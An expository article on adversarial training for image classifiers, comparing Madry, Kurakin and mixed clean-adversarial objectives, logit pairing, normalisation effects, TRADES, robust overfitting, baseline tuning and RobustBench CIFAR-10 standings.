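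The min-max objective can be used with any norm, so a developer who cares about l2 attacks can define S as the set of perturbations within an l2 budget and run PGD inside it. One CIFAR-10 network trained for l2 robustness kept 69.24% accuracy when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* extends the training to several norms at once, so that the robustness claim covers all of them.

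## Does it help to keep clean images in the batch?

Madry training attacks every image in the batch, while Kurakin training leaves half of them clean. Kurakin and colleagues tried larger shares of adversarial images and found little benefit, but they tested the resulting models only against the one-step attack used in training. Researchers who repeated the comparison with multi-step attacks reached opposite conclusions, partly because they used "adversarial training" to mean several different objectives.

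### Three objectives with one name

For a batch of m photographs, the three losses are:

Kurakin training: [ Σ over clean images of L(x_i, y_i) + λ · Σ over adversarial images of L(x_i_adv, y_i) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Paired mix: (1/m) · Σ over all images of [ α · L(x_i, y_i) + (1 − α) · L(x_i + δ_i, y_i) ]

Madry training: (1/m) · Σ over all images of L(x_i + δ_i, y_i)

The paired mix, which Goodfellow and colleagues used with FGSM, includes the clean and adversarial versions of every image, and α sets the weight of the clean one. Setting α to 0 gives Madry training, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training.

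The two mixed losses are similar, but they differ more in how much computation they need. If the images to attack are chosen at random, the Kurakin loss averages out over many batches to a paired mix with α = (m − k)/[(m − k) + λk], which is 0.77 with the 2016 settings. With a ten-step attack, one training step takes about 6 times as much computation as an ordinary step if half the batch is adversarial, 11 times with Madry training, and 12 times with the paired mix.

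The choice between these losses matters when a network cannot get close to zero loss on every allowed version of every image, as on ImageNet.

Papers often use different names for training on both clean and adversarial images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, call an even mix of clean images and their adversarial versions "standard adversarial training". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, call it Hybrid-AT and use Classical-AT for Madry training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, both give equal weight to clean and adversarial losses and call this adversarial training. A reader therefore has to check the loss formula before treating a result as evidence about the min-max objective.

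### The dispute over ImageNet

The confusion affected the first attempts to bring PGD training to ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues used a paired mix of clean and adversarial images with equal weights, which they called mixed-minibatch PGD, or M-PGD. They wrote that it performed better than literally solving the min-max problem and helped maintain clean accuracy, but gave no figures for a network trained only on adversarial images. They still presented their experiment as the answer to whether the defence of Mądry and colleagues scales to ImageNet.

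They also proposed adversarial logit pairing. Logits are the scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the mixed loss for any difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version:

Loss = M-PGD loss + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖f(x_i) − f(x_i + δ_i)‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the logits for two classes are 5 and 1 on the clean image and 3 and 2 on the attacked one, the squared differences sum to 4 + 1 = 5. The penalty adds information that the labels lack, because the labels indicate only that both images show a cat, and the penalty links the attacked image to the particular photograph it was made from.

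These are the accuracies that Kannan et al. reported on ImageNet at a budget of 16, under the most damaging of their white-box attacks:

| Training | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Kurakin training | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| M-PGD | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| M-PGD with logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

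The attacks were targeted and took at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the attack for longer on a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the class the attacker had chosen. Logit pairing had caused gradient masking by making the loss bumpier around some images, so the attack took longer but still succeeded.

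This does not quite refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also reported, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, that the model Engstrom and colleagues broke had been trained on clean images plus the pairing penalty, without the adversarial half of the M-PGD loss. Still, a ten-step test was too weak to establish the 27.9%.

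Engstrom and colleagues also introduced an error about Madry training. Their table of claimed accuracies attributes the 1.5% figure to Madry et al., but Kannan and colleagues had listed it for the network of Kurakin et al. Even the correct PGD figure, 3.9%, comes from the mixed loss. Engstrom and colleagues knew that the objectives differ and wrote that the clean term "fundamentally changes" the optimisation problem. They also noted that Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted attacks, which do not maximise the loss for the correct class. Neither paper contains a measurement of Madry training on ImageNet.

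Mosbach and colleagues compared half-adversarial with fully adversarial batches on three smaller datasets, including MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller images. The perturbation limit was 76.5 out of 255 on MNIST and 16 out of 255 on the others. The default attack used 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the others, while the strongest used 200 to 400 steps and 100 to 10,000 restarts.

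| Dataset | Adversarial share | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | 100% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the differences between mixed and fully adversarial training under the strongest attack were too small to distinguish from chance in a test of 1,000 images, and keeping clean images in the batch raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points. On Tiny ImageNet, the two networks looked equally robust under the default attack, but the mixed network was seven points less accurate under the strongest one. Logit pairing raised the mixed network's accuracy there from 9.4% to 13.5%. When added to fully adversarial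 training, it raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

### A controlled test

Xie and Yuille's *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) settled much of the dispute by training networks on full ImageNet with the same code and settings. They trained ResNet-152 against a 30-step PGD attack with a budget of 16, aimed at a random class. They started with an even mix of paired clean and adversarial images, then removed a growing share of the clean images while keeping all the adversarial ones. They tested the networks with PGD, also aimed at a random class, using up to 2,000 steps.

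| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

The network trained with all the clean images had much higher clean accuracy than the network trained without them, and slightly higher robust accuracy against a ten-step attack. Against a 2,000-step attack, however, its robust accuracy was 18.3 points lower. It lost 5.7 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, while the adversarial-only network lost 0.4, so an even longer attack would probably widen the gap. Removing clean images did not always help, since robust accuracy fell to 15.3% when 60% of them remained. Logit pairing with all the clean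 images reached 23.0%, only 2.1 points more than the plain mix.

The 39.2% is not comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 figures, because making the model predict one randomly chosen class out of 1,000 is harder for an attacker than causing any mistake.

Mixed training also depended much more on a strong training attack. Xie and Yuille varied the number of PGD steps used in training and again tested with 2,000 steps:

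| PGD steps in training | Adversarial images only | Paired mix |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% |

The mixed network trained with five steps still scored 41.5% under a ten-step attack and 78.6% on clean images. It was almost as accurate as an ordinary network on clean photographs and fairly robust on images similar to those it had trained on, but a longer attack found images that it misclassified.

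These results show how a ten-step test could make mixing look attractive in 2018, but they do not explain why M-PGD did so badly even in that test. Kannan and colleagues measured 3.9% for M-PGD, while the mixed ResNet-152 trained with ten steps scored 56.6% under a ten-step attack. However, Kannan and colleagues reported the worst result over eight kinds of attack, some aimed at the least likely class, and they used a different network, Inception v3, and different training settings.

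### Is batch normalisation to blame?

Xie and Yuille attributed the harm from clean images to batch normalisation. For each unit in a layer, batch normalisation computes

output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the batch, and the scale γ and offset β are weights that the network learns. At test time, the network uses stored running averages of μ and σ.

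Under the two-domain hypothesis, clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so a single μ and σ cannot describe both. Suppose a unit's values average 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an even mix, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. After normalisation, the clean values average −0.71 and the adversarial ones 0.71. Normalising each group separately would centre both on 0.

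Xie and Yuille tested this with a network that had separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images but shared all other weights. After training on the full paired mix, the network scored 38.3% under 2,000-step PGD when using its adversarial layers, close to the 39.2% for adversarial-only training. Using its clean layers, it scored 79.3% on clean images, slightly above the 78.9% from ordinary training. But images in deployment don't come labelled as clean or attacked. If the network uses the adversarial layers for all of them, its clean accuracy is 64.4%, only 2.1 points higher than with adversarial-only training.

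A second experiment avoided this problem by using group normalisation, which computes μ and σ separately for each image, so the mixture cannot affect them. The mixed network scored 39.0% under attack and 67.5% on clean images. This matched the robustness of adversarial-only training with 5.2 points more clean accuracy, and is the paper's best result for keeping clean images.

Later experiments undermined both this result and the explanation for it. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained ResNet-50 on a paired mix at a budget of 4 and tested it with untargeted attacks. With every weight shared, robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training, whether the network used batch, group or layer normalisation. Group and layer normalisation both work on one image at a time. Rebuffi and colleagues think that Xie and Yuille's targeted attack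 was too weak to reveal the collapse. But their own standard training attack had only two steps, and mixed training seems to need a long attack, so this may account for part of the collapse.

Rebuffi and colleagues then shared μ and σ between clean and adversarial images and separated only the scales and offsets. Robust accuracy matched that of the network with fully separate layers, at more than 34%. Zhang and colleagues tested each combination on CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD in training. These are accuracies under AutoAttack, using the adversarial settings wherever the network had two:

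| Mean and standard deviation | Scale and offset | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Separate | Shared | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Shared | Separate | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Separate | Separate | 46.2% | 23.1% |

At a budget of 8, separating either pair restored most of the robustness. At 16, separating the scales and offsets restored all of it, while separating the means and standard deviations restored less than half. The fully shared network at a budget of 8 had scored 49.8% under ten-step PGD, close to the fully separate network's 51.3%, so the usual short test would again not have revealed the failure. The failure also conflicts with Xie and Yuille's suggestion that mixing is safe on small datasets or at a budget of 8.

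Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the other evidence for two domains. Xie and Yuille had plotted the stored means and variances of the clean and adversarial layers and found large differences, but the two kinds of image had passed through layers with different scales and offsets. When both kinds went through layers with the same scales and offsets, the differences nearly disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that mixed training gives a network two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, which compete for the same weights. One remedy is to give each task a few weights of its own. Another is to keep all weights shared and penalize differences between the predicted probabilities on clean and attacked images. At a budget of 16, this penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 23.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%, but the higher figure came from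 a network with almost no robustness.

Wang and colleagues removed batch normalisation altogether. Their method, NoFrost, trains a ResNet designed to work without normalisation layers on an even paired mix. On ImageNet at a budget of 8, it reached 74.1% clean accuracy, compared with 59.3% for the same mix with batch normalisation and 76.1% for ordinary training. Under 20-step PGD, NoFrost scored 22.5% and the mix with batch normalisation scored 13.6%, but under a shortened version of AutoAttack the scores were only 9.4% and 6.2%. Rebuffi and colleagues likewise say that removing batch normalisation keeps clean accuracy high but harms robustness to stronger attacks. Wang and colleagues also leave Madry training out of their main comparison, so it can't show that a mix without normalisation is better than dropping the clean images.

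### Why multi-step training failed in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues could not make a network robust by training on multi-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues could. Their experiments differed in at least seven ways, and later studies have varied only some of these differences separately:

| Difference | Closest controlled evidence |
|---|---|
| Clean images in the batch | On ImageNet, removing them raised accuracy from 20.9% to 39.2% |
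| Length of the training attack | Going from 5 to 30 steps added 20.9 points with clean images and 3.3 without |
| Size of the network | Going from 152 to 638 layers added 4.5 points, without clean images |
| Dataset | Clean images reduced robustness on Tiny ImageNet but not on MNIST or CIFAR-10 |
| Random start of the attack | No comparison on ImageNet with and without one |
| Lower weight on adversarial images | No comparison with multi-step attacks |
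| Random or fixed budget | On CIFAR-10 only, where random budgets lowered accuracy at a budget of 8 from 43.1% to 39.2% |

The clean images are the best-supported explanation. Removing them made a far larger difference on ImageNet than quadrupling the network's depth, which counts against the original guess that multi-step training mainly needed much larger models. However, the test used ResNet-152, which is already a large network, and Xie and Yuille did not repeat it on Inception v3.

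They checked several other settings while trying to reproduce logit pairing. With ten-step training attacks, changes to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the number of processors and the network left accuracy under 2,000-step PGD between 0.7% and 3.3%. Switching to 30-step training attacks raised it to 23.0%. Some of these runs started the attack from the clean image part of the time, but none always did, so they do not show how BIM would have performed.

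Kurakin and colleagues reported that multi-step training significantly reduced clean accuracy, yet Xie and Yuille's full mix lowered it by less than a point. Something else must have contributed to the 2016 failure, but it is hard to say what without published figures from that attempt.

### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Even if clean images weaken a defence, a developer may want them to help preserve accuracy on clean inputs. Some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Tsipras et al. with showing that accuracy and robustness can inherently conflict for certain data distributions.

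For example, suppose the label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Another 100 features each equal 0.3y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these weak features is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. Shifting the weak features by −0.6y makes them look exactly like those of the opposite class, so a classifier that relies on their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. No classifier can achieve both 99.9% accuracy without an attack and 90% accuracy under attack, regardless of training time or network size.

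This may not hold for real images, but Ilyas et al. argue that they contain many features like the weak ones, which help a network classify clean images but fail under small perturbations. Robust training makes the network stop using these features.

The size of the sacrifice depends on the budget used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Madry training at several budgets and tested each network with 20-step PGD:

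| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at budget 2 | Accuracy at budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 79.3% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |

Giving up the first two points of clean accuracy brings by far the largest gain in robustness. Training at a budget of 1 raises accuracy at a budget of 2 from 8.9% to 76.8%. After that, each further point of robustness requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues had drawn budgets at random because training at a fixed budget gave robustness only at that budget. This is much less of a problem with PGD, since the network trained at a budget of 8 is only 3.5 points behind the best network when both are tested at 2.

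TRADES, which Zhang et al. introduced in 2019, makes the trade-off an explicit part of the loss. *SORA* gives the objective as

minimise over θ: E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is β = 6. If the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. The total loss is then 0.11 + 6 × 0.23, about 1.5.

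In the TRADES loss, only the clean term uses the correct label. The other term penalises the network if its output on any allowed version of an image differs from its output on the clean image, whether or not the clean output is right. The attack therefore uses ten PGD steps to maximise the divergence between these two outputs instead of the cross-entropy. A similar penalty made mixed training work for Zhang and colleagues in 2024.

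Such a penalty can still interfere with learning the classes. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied a paired mix with a penalty on differences between the network's internal representations of the two images. For more than 40% of the weights, the gradient of the penalty pointed against the gradient of the classification loss. They argue that the penalty pulls each representation towards the other. To stop it pulling the clean representation towards the corrupted one, they treated the clean representation as a constant. They also used separate batch normalisation for clean images during training. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose from 86.3% to 88.3% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.2% to 48.0%. The finished network uses the same layers for every image, so adversarial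 images don't have to be identified first.

Evidence that TRADES improves on Madry training is mixed. In Hou and Liu's experiments, TRADES with a penalty weight of 2 scored 81.9% on clean images and 41.5% at a budget of 8, both lower than Madry training scored at the same budget. With a weight of 0.2, it scored 91.5% and 3.3%, whereas Madry training at a budget of 2 scored 91.1% and 28.7%. They did not report results for the usual weight of 6, but they cite an earlier finding that simply changing the training budget gives comparable trade-offs. *FrameShield* (2025), which is about detecting unusual events in video, reports that TRADES slightly raised clean accuracy but noticeably lowered robustness on every dataset tried.

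### Mixing to improve clean accuracy

Mixing clean and adversarial images makes the most sense when nobody expects an attack. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used adversarial images as extra training data to make networks more accurate on ordinary photographs. Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean images paired with their adversarial versions. It uses separate batch-normalisation layers for the adversarial images and discards those layers after training.

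On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-152 from 79.0% to 79.8%, while the same mix with shared layers lowered it to 77.0%. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were greater on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, EfficientNet-B7 improved from 37.7% to 44.7%.

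Xie and colleagues used budgets between 1 and 4, well below the 16 of the earlier ImageNet work. Small networks did best with the weakest attack, and separate layers mattered less for large networks. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% even with shared layers, so mixing can improve clean accuracy on ImageNet without separate layers if the network is large enough and the attack is weak enough. This partly restores Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that adversarial training works as a regulariser.

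The improvement in clean accuracy does not come with robustness to deliberate attacks. With its clean layers, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 94.9% on clean images and 0.1% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. With its adversarial layers, it scored 82.8% on clean images and 46.2% under the same attack.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that these two modes can share almost all of a network's weights. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights and kept separate versions of only one input, a list of 768 learned numbers, for clean and adversarial images. The clean mode scored 83.6% on ImageNet, 0.9 points above ordinary training, and the robust mode scored 49.9% under PGD at a budget of 4. After training, a developer can average the two lists in different proportions to choose a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness.

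Hou and Liu extend this idea to a continuous range of settings. Their network takes the attack budget as an extra input and adjusts its scales and offsets to match. On CIFAR-10 it scored 93.9% on clean images with the input set to 0, and 45.2% under attack at a budget of 8 with the input set to 8. Madry training at a budget of 8 gave 84.1% on clean images and 43.1% under attack with a single setting. The comparison favours the newer network because its input was matched to each test, and a real attacker does not announce the budget. A defender who must choose one setting in advance still has to give up some clean accuracy for robustness.

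## What makes these procedures reference defences

An undefended network's accuracy under PGD is close to zero, so almost any defence looks good by comparison. Researchers therefore compare new methods with a reference defence, a training procedure that others can repeat exactly and whose claimed robustness has held up against strong attacks by independent researchers. A new method must beat the reference defence under the same conditions.

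Madry training is a reference defence against multi-step attacks. Madry and colleagues published their code and networks, and years of outside attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about three points. RobustBench still lists this network, with 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. A new method has to beat it, but doing so is no longer impressive because it ranks 79th of 98 defended networks.

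Kurakin training is just as easy to repeat, since the 2016 paper gives the batch, the loss weights and the distribution of budgets. But it fails against multi-step attacks, so outperforming it on those attacks proves very little. It is an early source of the mixed objective, and researchers use it to show what goes wrong with one-step training. One-step training still appears in comparisons for this reason. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tests FGSM training alongside PGD training and TRADES, and four of the FGSM network's accuracies are below 2%.

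Even Madry training's min-max objective does not determine when to stop training or how strongly to limit the size of the weights. When a new method is compared with Madry training, these choices can affect the results more than the method itself does.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. The learning rate dropped after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

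They named this robust overfitting. It develops more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, affects PGD training too, and usually leaves much of the robustness in place. It surprised people used to ordinary training, where test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so developers train for as long as they can.

The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. These are some of their results, converted from error rates to accuracies under PGD:

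| Dataset | Norm and budget (out of 255) | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | l-infinity, 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 128 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, they took a robust network that other researchers had released and simply continued training it.

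The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best during training. Most of TRADES's apparent advantage over Madry training came from comparing a network that was stopped early with one that was not. The published TRADES network, whose training stopped just after the learning rate dropped, had 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Madry and colleagues had trained to the end. When Rice and colleagues applied early stopping to PGD training, with the same network design and test attack, they got 57.7%. When they let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

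The best version was chosen by its score on the test images, which is bad practice because it flatters the result. In a check on a smaller network, 1,000 training images were set aside and used to decide when to stop training. The version chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on them, so choosing on test images made little difference here.

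Other remedies for overfitting worked less well. Networks that Rice and colleagues trained with penalties on large weights, cutout (which blanks out a square of each image) or mixup (which blends pairs of images) scored between 44.8% and 51.2% at the end of training. Larger networks reached a higher peak but still declined afterwards. Only adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier clearly improved on early stopping, raising the best accuracy to 59.8%. This suggests that PGD training on CIFAR-10 was short of data, and later leaderboard results support this.

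### Weight decay and other settings

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that PGD training did much better in the experiments of Rice and colleagues than in the original paper, even without early stopping. They collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found little agreement. The number of passes through the data ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. Only two of the methods used early stopping.

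The setting that mattered most was weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update:

θ ← θ − η · (∇θ L + w · θ)

Here w is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and w = 0.0005, each update shrinks the weights by 0.005% in addition to the usual gradient step. The 21 methods used three values of w: 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. Pang and colleagues trained the same wide network with each. Increasing w from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 49.5% to 56.6%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 85.9% to 86.1%.

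Combining their results with the RobustBench entry shows how far the same objective can go:

| PGD training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Retrained with early stopping, w = 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| Retrained with early stopping, w = 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| The same settings, with layers twice as wide | 86.97% | 53.26% |

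The first three rows use the same network design, and Mądry and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.0002. The 4.7-point gain between the first two rows therefore comes from early stopping and other changes to the training run, such as its length. Weight decay alone adds another 3.5 points. In total, robust accuracy rises by more than nine points without any change to the min-max objective.

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, which makes it possible to see how an undertuned baseline distorts a comparison. All four networks below have the same design, and their developers tested them at the same budget of 8:

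| Training | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| PGD | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the higher weight decay, TRADES is 1.6 points more robust than PGD and 2.0 points less accurate on clean images. A paper that compared TRADES at the higher setting with PGD at the lower one would report a robustness gain of 5.1 points. With the settings swapped, PGD would appear 1.3 points more robust. So TRADES has a small robustness advantage that early stopping does not remove, but comparing the methods at different weight decays could triple or reverse it.

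The same problem affects claims about fast training. With a weight decay of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues got 44.06% under AutoAttack from random-start FGSM training on this network. That is nearly the same as the original Madry network's score but eight points below their own PGD result. Training length may explain part of the gap, since the FGSM run made only 15 passes through the data and the PGD run made up to 110.

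The optimiser and batch size also affect robustness. Training a smaller network with Adam instead of the usual stochastic gradient descent with momentum lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the wide network's accuracy under ten-step PGD by 6.4 points, but by only 1.1 points if the learning rate rose in proportion. Gradually increasing the learning rate or the budget at the start of training had almost no effect. Pang and colleagues recommend a batch size of 128, momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005 as a baseline for CIFAR-10, and warn that this advice may not carry over to other datasets.

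### Gains that disappear under a stronger test

A fair comparison needs a strong attack as well as a well-tuned baseline. One variant of PGD training stops the attack early on each image, so the network learns from weaker adversarial examples. When Pang and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only from 53.6% to 53.2%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.0%. The method had traded some robustness for clean accuracy, and ten-step PGD barely detected the loss.

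AutoAttack can also be too weak. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. This matters most for defences that add a component to a network someone else has already trained, because the original network provides a direct comparison:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest known attack |
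|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation, and MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features. Each appeared to improve the original network by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but scored below it under a better attack. For the neural ODE, adding adversarial images generated against the original network was enough to show this. The better attack on MeanSparse used BPDA.

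Shortcuts in testing can produce smaller errors. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computation by using a quarter of the test images and omitting one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its figures are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. The paper tests its baselines in the same way, so its comparisons remain fair. But anyone who tested a new method this way and copied the baseline's score from the leaderboard would overstate the new method's advantage by about half a point.

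A baseline can also be named after a procedure without using its loss. Kannan and colleagues, for example, used a mixed loss to judge whether Madry training scales to ImageNet.

### CIFAR-10 standings in 2026

RobustBench shows what several years of work have added to Madry training. These entries are from its CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, for an l-infinity budget of 8. The first number in a network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a standard network.

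| Entry | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry et al., 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice et al., 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Gowal et al., 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal et al., 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
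| Gowal et al., 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang et al., 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson et al., 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top network on RobustBench had access to 6,000 generated images for every real one. These images come from models trained to produce new pictures resembling the training set. RobustBench mentions them in a separate note and does not count them as extra data, so a reader who looks only at the extra-data column could think the network was trained only on CIFAR-10.

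Four of the rows use the same WideResNet-70-16 design. Adding images from outside the dataset raised its robust accuracy by 8.7 points, and the 2023 entry, which uses generated images, is 13.6 points above the entry with no added images. Clean accuracy rose by 5.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. Wang et al. did better than Gowal et al. with half as many generated images. The title of their paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, attributes the improvement to better image generators, although the two training recipes may differ in other ways.

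Larger networks have helped much more when there was enough training data. In experiments by Gowal et al., going from WideResNet-34-20 to the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy by only 0.3 points without additional images. With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy was 58.50% for the small ResNet-18, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. The ResNet-18 trained with generated images was more robust than the WideResNet-70-16 trained without them. This fits the earlier evidence that the wide network of Mądry and colleagues overfitted its training images.

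New training methods have contributed less. The best entry that lists no outside or generated images, from a 2024 paper on data filtering, has 86.10% clean accuracy and 58.09% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 4.7 points higher than that of the early-stopped PGD network of 2020, which has the same architecture, and 15.6 points lower than that of the top entry. Comparing a new method that uses generated images with a baseline that doesn't will therefore greatly overstate the method's benefit.

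RobustBench does not record which attack each network was trained on, so it does not show how many still use PGD. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes all 98 defended networks as adversarially trained, but at least one relies on a curvature penalty instead. The three entries that RobustBench labels as fast adversarial training rank 78th, 80th and 82nd, with robust accuracies between 43% and 45%.

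The leaderboard has also become less active. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the project's code as March 2025. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the Bartoldson et al. network as first. Stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

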